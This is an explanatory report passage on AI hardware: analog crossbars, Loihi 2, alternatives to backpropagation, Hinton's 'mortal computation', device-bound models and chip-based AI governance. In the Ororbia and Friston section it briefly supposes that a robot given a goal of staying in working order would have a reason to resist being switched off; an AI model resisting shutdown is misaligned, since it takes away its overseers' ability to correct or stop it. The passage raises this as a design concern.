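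A small laboratory comparison can't show whether lock-in to GPUs is inefficient, because GPUs have had nearly two decades of tuning for general computing. A more informative test would develop an alternative on a known budget, at several model sizes, and track how quickly it improves per dollar spent. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone can know how good a neglected technology would have become. They are probably right about past technologies, but a funder could pay to test a current one. If the alternative caught up quickly on a small budget, the case for inefficient lock-in would become much stronger. If it stayed far behind after engineers had written good kernels and built suitable chips for it, hardware would no longer be a convincing explanation for the gap.

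## Would analog, in-memory and neuromorphic chips need new learning algorithms?

Chips that compute with analog currents or spikes instead of ordinary digital arithmetic mostly don't need new learning algorithms if they only run finished models. Engineers can train a model on GPUs with backpropagation, adapt it to the chip's imperfections and copy the weights across. Training on the chip itself is much harder, because these devices often can't meet the requirements of backpropagation.

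### How a crossbar multiplies a vector by a matrix

In-memory computing means computing inside the memory that stores the weights. A common analog form is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device represents a weight by its adjustable conductance, which is how easily current flows through it.

The chip turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to one row of the grid. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage, so each device does one multiplication. All the devices in a column feed the same wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law their currents add up there. The current in column j is

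Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + …

which is one entry of the product of the vector and the matrix. If a column has two devices with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the devices pass 2 and 3 microamperes and the wire carries 5. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually encode each weight in a pair of devices and subtract one current from the other, an arrangement that appears in *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*.

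A 256 × 256 crossbar does 65,536 multiplications at once without loading any weights. The same job leaves most of a GPU idle. But the crossbar still multiplies dense matrices, and a weight of zero takes up as much space as any other, so it would favour many of the same networks as a GPU.

### Noise, drift and conversion

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas et al., 2025) describes several sources of error in analog in-memory chips. Programming noise is the error that remains after the chip has repeatedly written and checked a device's conductance. Read noise varies from one reading to the next. Phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the arrangement of a material's atoms, also drifts: its conductance falls over time. IBM researchers explain in *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* that a model can therefore change from one day to the next. Calibration can correct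 constant errors but not random ones.

The chip also has to convert digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers. Its converters have fixed ranges, so they cut off very large values and lose very small ones in rounding. Büchel's team notes that the power and area analog circuits need grow exponentially with precision. For IBM's 64-core chip, *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* reports an effective precision of 3 to 4 bits, or 8 to 16 distinct levels. The chip's high-precision mode reduces its top speed from 63.1 to 16.1 trillion operations per second.

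Attention suits a crossbar less well than an ordinary layer does, because it multiplies queries by keys the model has just computed. The chip would have to write new keys into its memory for every token and convert a score for each pair of tokens to digital form. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) warns that this conversion can cancel out the savings in area and energy. One proposed design stores the keys and values in gain cells, a type of memory, and keeps the scores in analog form between the two multiplications. Recent designs of this kind replace softmax with a simpler function or move the step that makes the weights add up to one. Their designers often change the computation itself, whereas programmers who adapted attention to GPUs changed how the chip performs it.

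### Transformers on analog chips

Researchers have run small transformers on real analog hardware. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin and Rasch stored a language model's 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million phase-change devices, about four per weight. The model's measured accuracy on seven language tasks was on average 1.8% below that of the digital version. IBM has also run a speech recognition network with 45 million weights, according to *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*. That network needed no extra training for the analog hardware, but the chip had no digital processors, so some supporting computation ran elsewhere.

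The evidence for larger language models comes from simulation. Büchel's team used measurements from the 64-core chip to model its programming noise, then added this noise to the weights of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. To make the models more robust, the team had each one generate 20 billion tokens and trained a copy on them to reproduce the original's predictions. During training, the team added random noise to the weights in the forward pass and used the noise-free weights in the backward pass. They also clipped large weights, which helped more than adding noise did. Clipping lets the chip map the other weights to higher conductances, where the noise is smaller relative to the signal.

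The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over nine tests and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The 4-bit column shows results for SpinQuant, which rounds weights for digital chips.

| Model and test | Digital, 16-bit | Digital, 4-bit weights | Analog noise, no adaptation | Analog noise, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0 | 67.6 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9 | 74.8 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
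| Llama-3.2-1B, average | 45.5 | 42.4 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8 | 37.4 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

Adaptation recovered about half of the average loss. Büchel and colleagues call the result comparable to 4-bit digital models, but the digital version in the table did better in every row. That version had the advantage of setting its input range separately for each token, which is possible on a GPU but would add a lot of overhead on an analog chip. A customer would therefore need a large energy saving to prefer the analog chip. The simulation also somewhat favored the analog hardware, since it assumed that digital circuits would compute attention in 16 bits, and the main tests left out drift and read noise.

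Assumptions about noise matter even more for a larger model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes training small extra matrices, called adapters, to compensate for the errors that analog noise causes. On a reasoning task, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B under analog noise from 38.0% to 70.7%, still about 15 points below the digital model. With less noise, the gap could shrink to 2.5 points. Determining which gap is more realistic would require a chip large enough to hold the model.

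All of this adaptation used backpropagation on digital machines. Adapting Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 Nvidia V100s, so anyone using this method to prepare a model for an analog chip would still need GPUs.

### Language models on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, meaning its units communicate through sparse, event-driven spikes. It is digital, so it has no analog noise. Each chip has 120 small cores that store their weights locally, and a core can skip work when an input or a weight is zero.

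Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. Every weight in the model's main matrices is −c, 0 or c, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input and then rescale the total. A recurrent layer replaces attention. After rounding to Loihi's number formats, the model averaged 39.8% on six language tests, compared with 39.6% before rounding and 41.1% for a similar transformer. Rounding therefore did not lower accuracy, though replacing the transformer may have lowered it by about 1.5 points.

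The team measured this accuracy on a GPU and ran only one block of the network on a single Loihi 2 chip. Its speed and energy figures for the full model are estimates. The table compares them with measurements on an H100 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. All figures are for texts of 16,000 tokens and one user.

| Model and chip | Tokens generated per second | Energy per generated token | Energy per token when reading |
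|---|---|---|---|
| 370M recurrent model, Loihi 2 (estimated) | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ |
| Same model, H100 | 13.5 | 9,800 mJ | 0.9 mJ |
| 400M transformer, Jetson Orin Nano | 12.8 | 1,200 mJ | 11.5 mJ |

Generating text for one user is the H100's weakest case. When the H100 processed many tokens of a long input together, it used only a quarter of the energy estimated for Loihi 2. The comparison supports using Loihi 2 in a small device with one user, but provides little evidence about data centres.

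A later project made the model's activity sparser. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates that the sparser model would read text 3.5 times faster and generate it 5.4 times faster, with the same reductions in energy per token. These figures are calculated from measurements of the original model on 24 chips.

Measured results exist for much smaller networks, but they also need careful reading. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) reports that a network that detects machine faults by sound used 126 times less dynamic energy on Loihi 2 than on an Nvidia V100S. Dynamic energy excludes the energy a chip uses even when idle. In the test with preloaded inputs, dynamic energy was only 5% of the Loihi system's total. The system had 16 chips, though the network would have fitted on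 one, so a smaller system would use less energy when idle.

### What backpropagation asks of a chip

In the backward pass, error signals go through each layer's weight matrix in the opposite direction to the inputs. The correction for each weight is then the error at its output times the activation at its input. This procedure makes several demands on a chip:

| Demand | Analog crossbar | Spiking chip such as Loihi 2 | Optical or mechanical system |
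|---|---|---|---|
| Store each layer's activations until the errors arrive | Needs separate memory | Needs memory for every time step | Needs sensors and separate memory |
| Use the same weights forwards and backwards | Can do this by driving the columns and reading the rows | Usually needs a second copy of the weights | Possible in some optical systems |
| Make small, symmetric changes to weights | Fails, because steps up and down differ | Can do this within its number precision | Depends on the controls |
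| Know the slope of every function | Digital circuits can supply it | Fails, because a spike has no useful slope | Often fails, because the exact function is unknown |

Backpropagation needs the same weights in the forward and backward passes, which researchers call the weight transport problem. One way around it is feedback alignment, which sends the errors back through fixed random weights. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review of learning methods for analog hardware, reports that a version of this method loses accuracy, especially in convolutional and recurrent networks.

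A crossbar doesn't need that workaround, because its devices conduct in both directions. Its main difficulty is with weight updates. According to *Neural Network Training with Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (2022), all analog resistive devices so far have had asymmetric steps. Büchel and colleagues call analog in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training".

### Changing backpropagation to suit the hardware

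Tiki-Taka, a method introduced in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019), deals with devices whose upward and downward steps differ in size. Suppose an upward pulse raises a weight w by 0.01 × (1 − w), and a downward pulse lowers it by 0.01 × (1 + w). At w = 0.5, the steps are 0.005 up and 0.015 down, so one pulse each way leaves the weight at about 0.49 instead of returning it to 0.5. Training produces many such pairs, because different examples often push a weight in opposite directions. These pairs pull every weight towards zero, where the steps are equal, even if that increases the network's error.

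Tiki-Taka divides the weights between two arrays. The first receives the corrections and stays close to the point where its upward and downward steps are equal. It drifts back to zero if the corrections cancel out, but settles above or below zero if they keep pointing the same way. The chip regularly reads this array and makes small changes in the same direction to the second, which holds the longer-lasting part of the weights. The gradients still come from backpropagation, and Tiki-Taka changes only how they are applied.

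Real devices also have a limited number of levels, so a correction smaller than one step may disappear. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, add up small corrections until they are large enough to write. They also reshape the inputs to reduce errors in both passes, which improved results when they trained adapters for Llama-3-8B with noisy computation. Llama-3-8B is much larger than the models in most work on analog training, but its pretrained weights stayed fixed.

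In spiking networks, the problem is the slope. A unit sends a spike if its internal value passes a threshold, so its output jumps from 0 to 1. Everywhere else the slope is zero, and since backpropagation multiplies errors by this slope, the corrections vanish. Surrogate gradients solve this by keeping the jump in the forward pass and using the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. With a threshold of 1 and an internal value u, the program might use

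slope = 1 / (1 + 10 × |u − 1|)²

If u is 0.9, the unit sends no spike, but the program uses a slope of 0.25 instead of zero, so the weight can still change. A similar trick lets engineers train networks with rounded weights, since rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Researchers usually train spiking networks on GPUs and then move them to a spiking chip.

Physics-aware training is for physical systems that nobody can describe exactly. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) run the forward pass on the physical system and measure its output, then use a digital model of the system to compute gradients for the backward pass. The model can be wrong as long as its gradient points in roughly the right direction. For example, if the true gradient for two weights is (3, 4) and the model gives (4, 3), a small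 step down the estimated gradient reduces the error 96% as much as an equally long step down the true one.

Wright's team trained an optical system, an electronic oscillator and a vibrating metal plate in this way. Because the forward pass runs on the physical device, training accounts for noise and manufacturing faults. But a digital computer still does the backward pass, which limits the energy savings during training.

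### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022, motivated by mortal computation, his term for learned behaviour that depends on one physical device. The algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The first pass uses a correct example, such as a picture of a 7 labelled 7, and the second uses an incorrect one, such as the same picture labelled 3. Each layer adjusts its weights so that its own score, for instance the sum of its squared outputs, is high for the correct example and low for the incorrect one.

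No error travels between layers, so the chip doesn't need reversed weights or stored activations from every layer. Each layer still has to calculate how its own weights affect its score. Momeni and colleagues describe a related method that compares the directions of the two passes' outputs. Its developers tested it on acoustic, microwave and optical networks.

The drawback is that an early layer gets no information about which outputs would help later layers. Some other methods that give each layer a separate goal have matched backpropagation at sorting images into up to 100 classes on digital computers, but Momeni and colleagues say it is far from clear that such methods can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

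### Equilibrium propagation by hand

Scellier and Bengio's method, introduced in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016), uses a physical system that settles into a state of low energy, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Take a network with one input x, one weight w and one output s, and let its energy be

E = s²/2 − wxs

In the free phase, the system receives the input and settles where the energy E is lowest. The slope of E with respect to s is zero there, so s − wx = 0 and s = wx. With x = 1 and w = 0.5, the output is 0.5.

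Suppose the correct output is y = 1 and the loss is C = (s − y)²/2. The true gradient of the loss with respect to the weight w is (wx − y)x = −0.5, so raising w would reduce the loss.

In the nudged phase, the chip pulls the output slightly towards the correct answer by adding a small share β of the cost to the energy. The system now settles where s − wx + β(s − y) = 0, which gives

s = (wx + βy) / (1 + β)

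With β = 0.1, the output moves to 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.545. The slope of the energy E with respect to the weight is −xs, which was −0.5 in the free phase and is now −0.545. The estimated gradient is the change divided by the nudge:

(−0.545 + 0.5) / 0.1 ≈ −0.455

This estimate has the right sign but is about 9% too small. A nudge of 0.01 gives a closer estimate, −0.495, but moves the output by only 0.005. If a noisy analog circuit could distinguish only 16 levels between 0 and 1, each step would be about 0.067, and the circuit might miss even the larger movement of 0.045. The nudge therefore has to be small enough to give an accurate gradient but large enough for the circuit to detect the change in output.

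With one weight, there is no error to propagate between layers. In a deeper network, the nudge at the output shifts the hidden units slightly through their connections, and these shifts carry the error information. Each weight then needs only the values of the two units it connects, measured in both phases. In *Equilibrium Propagation*, Scellier and Bengio point out that a single circuit can therefore handle both phases, while backpropagation needs special circuits for its second phase.

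The method still places some demands on the hardware. The connections must work equally in both directions, which is natural for a resistor but not for a typical spiking chip. The chip must also compare two states that occur at different times. Momeni and colleagues report that two hardware experiments used external memory for this, while others built two copies of the network. The weights still need small, accurate updates, so asymmetric devices remain a problem.

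*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) notes that equilibrium propagation is mathematically equivalent to a form of backpropagation for recurrent networks. It computes the same gradient through a different physical process, so it wouldn't by itself produce models that learn better from the same data.

### The largest tasks so far

| Method | Largest or most demanding task | Where it ran |
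|---|---|---|
| Tiki-Taka | Several types and sizes of network, with the accuracy of ideal devices | Simulation |
| Surrogate gradients | Language models whose units send only ones and zeros | Digital computers |
| Physics-aware training | A physical network with 10,000 adjustable parameters | Optical hardware with a digital model |
| Forward-Forward | Small optical networks | Laboratory hardware |
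| Equilibrium propagation | Reduced-size ImageNet pictures | Simulation |
| Equilibrium propagation, binary version | MNIST digits | A D-Wave machine |

Equilibrium propagation also came within 1% of the standard method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, according to *EqSpike*. On physical hardware, however, the tasks are still close to the handwritten-digit recognition that Cireşan's team used to test GPUs in 2010. *Training of physical neural networks* (Nature, 2025), a review by Momeni and colleagues, describes physical neural networks as still confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

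Loihi 2 has trained networks entirely on the chip, but only on small problems. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a network that learns new classes by storing and adjusting prototypes, or typical examples. With the same method, a learning step on a Jetson Orin's GPU used 183 times as much energy as on Loihi 2 and took 4.2 times as long. The most accurate method on that GPU used 403 times as much energy as Loihi 2, but its accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher after 25 examples of each class.

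In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart with about a thousandth of the energy that training took on a V100S GPU. The task is so small that it would leave most of a data-centre GPU idle, so Loihi 2's energy advantage would probably be much smaller for a network that could use the GPU fully.

### Which chips need a new algorithm?

Whether a chip needs a new algorithm depends mainly on whether a digital computer can help with the training:

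| Use of the chip | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Running a trained model on an analog crossbar | Backpropagation on GPUs, with simulated noise |
| Running a trained model on Loihi 2 | Backpropagation on GPUs, and a network with low-precision weights or sparse activity |
| Training on a crossbar with digital support | Backpropagation with a different update rule, such as Tiki-Taka |
| Training an optical or mechanical system with digital support | Physics-aware training |
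| Training without a digital computer | A method such as equilibrium propagation or Forward-Forward |

The commercial case for analog chips is strongest for running models, which only requires adapting how the models are trained. A company could sell analog chips to labs that continue to train on GPUs, and those labs would have no reason to give up backpropagation. This would reduce the use of GPUs for serving models but could leave paradigm lock-in in training unchanged.

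New algorithms matter most for chips that have to learn using very little power, perhaps in a sensor, and for attempts to train large models far more cheaply than GPUs can. Momeni and colleagues cite a potential 10,000-fold energy saving for training that relies on a system's own physics. They also think that physical networks would have to be thousands or even millions of times as efficient as digital chips to succeed commercially, because the existing infrastructure is hard to displace and digital models keep getting cheaper to run. Training even a medium-sized language model from scratch on such a chip, and counting the energy used by its memory and converters, would show whether savings on that scale are realistic.

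## What would it mean for a model to be bound to one piece of hardware?

A model is bound to one piece of hardware if its weights work properly only on the device it was trained on. Its owner couldn't copy it to a second device, or restore it from a backup after the first one failed. Today's large AI models, by contrast, are files of numbers that give nearly the same results on any suitable chip. Experiments and simulations with small circuits suggest that this dependence is real but often partial, and that engineers can remove much of it through training.

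### Hinton's case for mortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton made the case for device-bound machines in late 2022, when he introduced the Forward-Forward algorithm. He calls them mortal because what they have learned dies with the hardware. Digital computers need "high energy and precise fabrication" so that the same program runs identically on different machines, according to his abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He argues that this was worthwhile when people had to tell computers exactly what to do, but that a computer that learns from examples could instead use cheap, low-power analog parts that all behave a little differently. It would need a learning algorithm that can exploit those differences without an accurate model of them. Backpropagation requires such a model, so Hinton looked for an alternative.

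The drawback is that the weights then work properly on only one device. Suppose a connection on device A passes 20% more current than it should. If the network needs a strength of 0.6 there, training will settle on a weight of 0.5. On device B, where the same connection passes 20% too little, that weight gives a strength of only 0.4. An engineer who had measured both connections could restore the strength to 0.6 by writing 0.75 to device B. But a large network might have a trillion connections, many of which affect each other, and measuring them all could take more work than retraining. Whether a model is bound to its device therefore depends partly on how well anyone can measure that device.

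In an interview with the investment firm Radical Ventures, Hinton imagined a toaster with the power of GPT-3 that would cost a few dollars and run on a few watts. It would be "remarkably stupid" when new and would have to learn about bread from its owner. He said preparing a billion such computers would be "like having a billion toddlers", since each would need its own training.

### Thompson's circuit

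The best-known circuit of this kind appears in Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, a 1996 conference paper. Thompson evolved the circuit in a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, which has small logic cells that a program can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without a clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

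A program generated 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip for five seconds, and bred the next generation mostly from the better ones, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that circuit designers would normally ignore.

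Thompson then loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, evolution had restored perfect performance. At five seconds per test, those 100 generations amount to about seven hours of testing, compared with two to three weeks for the whole original experiment.

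Thompson didn't try the circuit on a second chip, which weakens the experiment as evidence for mortal computation. He expected that it might fail on one. The circuit worked across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures, so that they couldn't depend on any one chip.

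### Moving trained networks between analog chips

More recent work on neural networks finds much larger losses, though mostly in simulation. Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, simulated optical chips whose components differed slightly. They trained a small network to classify banknotes on one simulated chip, then copied its settings to 1,000 others. When the chips differed most, the network was at least 99.9% accurate on the chip it was trained on and 67.9% accurate on the others, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the differences were small, accuracy on the other chips stayed above 99.5%.

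For small differences, they also derived a simple rule for the squared error in a chip's operation. Let E be the average error on a chip with settings that ignore its particular flaws. If tuning the settings to one chip removes a share f of that error, then

error on the tuned chip = (1 − f) × E

error on other chips = (1 + f) × E

Correcting for one chip's flaws adds error on chips that don't share them. Tuning that removes 60% of the error on one chip therefore raises the error on the others by 60%, and tuning that removes all of it doubles the error on the others.

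Training can avoid much of this loss. When Bashir and colleagues trained the banknote network on 16 newly simulated chips at every step, it kept an average accuracy of 93.7% on unseen chips, even with the largest differences. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) instead look for settings at which small changes hardly affect the error. Both methods give up some of what Hinton wanted, because they discourage a network from relying on the quirks of one device.

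Training on a physical chip doesn't always bind a network to it. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that networks trained under a chip's constraints lost almost no accuracy when moved to new chips, again in simulation. The type of error probably explains the difference. A network can't learn to depend on read noise, so it has to become robust to it, but its weights can compensate for a flaw that stays the same throughout training. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as an advantage of training with the chip in the loop, which it is if the network will stay on that chip.

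Measurements on real chips are less dramatic. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports running the same 4,078 test images through five chips, ten times each. Accuracy differed somewhat between chips, and the standard deviation between runs on any one chip was less than 0.14%, or about six images. But the experiment compared the chips with a software version of the network, so it tested manufacturing differences, not what happens to a network that learned on one device.

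### Averaging weights and teaching by example

Identical digital models can learn from different data and pool the results. Suppose two copies both have a weight of 0.50. Training on separate data would change the weight by +0.04 in one copy and −0.01 in the other. Averaging the changes gives +0.015, so both copies move to 0.515 and each benefits from the other's data. Large training runs depend on this. Each of Pangu Ultra's 128 copies, for example, processed only about 100 billion tokens but benefited from all 13.2 trillion.

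Device-bound models can't average their weights, because the same weight has a different effect on each device. They have to use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process" for analog computers. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives his rough figures as 100 bits for a sentence and trillions of bits for an exchange of weights.

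The comparison depends on what the student receives from the teacher. The table assumes a model with a trillion 16-bit weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In the last row, the teacher sends its probability for every possible next token, also at 16 bits each.

| What one model sends another | Bits | Amount needed to match one exchange of weights |
|---|---|---|
| All its weight changes, once | 16 trillion | |
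| A sentence | about 100 | 160 billion sentences |
| A token with all its probabilities | about 2 million | about 8 million tokens |

These figures measure the capacity of each route, not the useful knowledge it carries. Many weight changes are noisy or redundant, and most of the probabilities are close to zero. Still, two device-bound machines could teach each other far faster than two people can, because machines can send full sets of probabilities. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says that digital models share information millions of times more efficiently than people do, but that comparison doesn't measure their lead over mortal computers.

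Most of the computation in distillation goes into training the student. Büchel's team used distillation to adapt Phi-3-mini to analog noise, which took 96 GPUs more than a week even though the student started with the original's weights. Copying those weights, 3.8 billion numbers at two bytes each, would take about six seconds over a 10-gigabit connection.

This difference helped change Hinton's mind about which kind of machine would win. In December 2022 he predicted a new type of computer that would no longer separate software from hardware, according to a ZDNET report quoted by New Savanna (2022). By May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, he was telling interviewers that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) gives two reasons for thinking that digital systems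 are probably far better at acquiring knowledge: thousands of copies can pool what they learn, and backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He still thinks analog computing uses much less energy.

### Ororbia and Friston's extension

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) turn Hinton's engineering proposal into a theory of intelligence. They argue that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from a system's efforts to survive in an environment that could destroy it, so artificial general intelligence may need mortal hardware. In their account, a mortal computer, like an organism, maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings and acts to keep itself going. They build the theory on the free energy principle, Friston's proposal that living things persist by reducing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense.

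They also write that moving data to and from separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on it, and that in-memory computing avoids this. But IBM's analog chips already compute in memory using weights copied from digital machines, so this saving doesn't require a model to be bound to one piece of hardware. Only the savings from using less precise parts might require that.

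Ororbia and Friston also cite Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 drawing its rated 700 watts at peak speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. Even if every FLOP erased a thousand bits, the chip would use about 250,000 times the minimum. The limit applies equally to mortal and digital machines, and both operate too far above it for it to favour either.

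The argument from survival is harder to test. Large language models do a wide range of intellectual work without a body or a need to stay alive, which counts against the idea that intelligence requires either. Ororbia and Friston could answer that such models lack the adaptability of animals, and a robot that had to maintain itself might well learn things that a text model doesn't. But a robot could have a reason to survive even if its weights can be copied, since engineers could give a digital robot the goal of staying in working order and still back up its weights. They would also have to consider that this goal gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off.

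### Chips that a factory can copy

A model is bound to a single chip when no usable copy of it exists anywhere else. Taalas builds a model's weights into a chip's wiring, but the model isn't bound to that one chip, because Taalas can manufacture the same chip many times and still has the original file.

| Type of model | What a new copy requires |
|---|---|
| Ordinary digital model | Copying a file |
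| Model wired into a chip, as at Taalas | Manufacturing another chip |
| Analog chip that runs weights from a file | Programming and calibrating another chip |
| Standard model that then adapted to one device | Copying the standard model and repeating the adaptation |
| Model that learned entirely from one device's unmeasured quirks | Teaching another device by example |

Calibration can take a lot of work even when the model exists as a file. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), a study of the BrainScaleS-2 analog chip, explains that precise calibration requires mapping a very large number of settings separately for each chip. Faster methods simplify this process, but the errors they leave can affect networks that are moved between chips.

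### Copying, theft, backup and safety tests

A company with a device-bound model couldn't serve a million users by loading the same file onto thousands of chips. It would have to train each device separately, and the resulting models would differ slightly.

Theft would also be harder, since stolen weights would be of little use without the device. A thief could still steal the device, or query it many times and train another model on the answers. Someone with physical access might also be able to read the weights. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes estimating an analog chip's weights by sending pulses into one input line at a time, measuring the outputs, and correcting for interference between lines. The thief would then have to translate the weights for a different device, which is easy only if both devices are well understood.

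The owner would have the same difficulty with backups. A record of the weights could help restore a device whose settings had drifted, but not replace one that had broken. Learning can also wear a device out. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives a lifetime of roughly a million to a billion write cycles for its memory devices. At one update per second, a million cycles would last less than 12 days and a billion about 32 years. A careful owner would keep the training data and regularly teach a spare device.

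Safety testing would be harder, because a test of one digital copy is good evidence of how the others will behave, while device-bound models might differ in exactly the rare cases that testers care about. In Bashir's simulations, differences between chips were most likely to change the network's answer when it had scored only slightly higher than an alternative. A developer would have to test every device or rely on samples. If 300 randomly chosen devices all passed, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the devices would fail the same test, which in a fleet of a million could still mean almost 10,000 failures.

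Repeating a test on the same device could be difficult too. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier optical network whose accuracy on handwritten digits fell from a theoretical 99% to 67% when the temperature changed by 0.2 °C. Testers would need to record and reproduce such conditions. If the device kept learning during the test, they couldn't reload the original weights and try again, as they can with a digital model, unless they could reset every part of the device to its earlier state.

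## Does hardware lock-in make governance through AI chips more stable?

Hardware-based governance means regulating AI through its chips, for example by limiting who can buy them. Both kinds of lock-in make this easier. Nearly all AI accelerators multiply dense matrices, so regulators can measure them on one scale. Dependence on Nvidia makes losing access to its chips more harmful, which gives export controls some of their force. But the more a control harms a country, the more reason that country has to fund its own chips and software. The small number of factories that can make advanced chips is probably a more stable basis for control, because it would remain even if every lab could easily switch vendors.

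### Why governments can regulate computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But an owner could hide a cluster underground, and most large data centres don't mainly do AI work, so finding a building doesn't show what runs inside. Power use can help reveal a cluster whoever makes its chips, as long as the hardware needs a lot of power. If physical networks ever delivered the potential 10,000-fold energy saving that Momeni's team cites, an equivalent cluster would need about 2.5 kilowatts, roughly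 as much as an electric kettle.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. This is true with or without lock-in. But exclusion has little effect if people can get something nearly as good elsewhere, and vendor lock-in makes such substitutes harder to get.

Measuring computing power relies on paradigm lock-in. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The same formula works for a TPU or an Ascend chip, but an analog chip is harder to rate. IBM's 64-core analog chip does 63.1 trillion operations per second, so it would score about 250 or 500, depending on whether a regulator counted its noisy arithmetic as 4-bit or 8-bit.

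The supply chain is concentrated at several points, and only some of that concentration is lock-in. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines TSMC relies on. They also report that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. Nvidia's share reflects vendor lock-in, but the figure excludes chips such as Google's TPU. In the 2026 estimate that includes them, Nvidia has more than 60% of AI computing power.

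### What each instrument depends on

| Instrument | Vendor lock-in | Paradigm lock-in | Concentrated manufacturing | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Some | Some | Strong | Advanced factories and good software outside US control |
| Training-compute thresholds | None | Strong | None | Methods that need fewer FLOPs, or machines that don't compute in FLOPs |
| Reporting by cloud providers | None | Weak | Weak | More training on privately owned chips or with small providers |
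| Mechanisms built into chips | Strong | Weak | Some | Buyers who move to chips without them |

### Export controls

Export controls rely most on concentrated manufacturing, because a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips needs somebody else to make a replacement. US rules restrict chips based on performance, whoever designed them, so a Chinese lab would gain little by switching from Nvidia to AMD. Vendor lock-in therefore matters to export controls mainly when the alternative is a company outside US control, such as Huawei.

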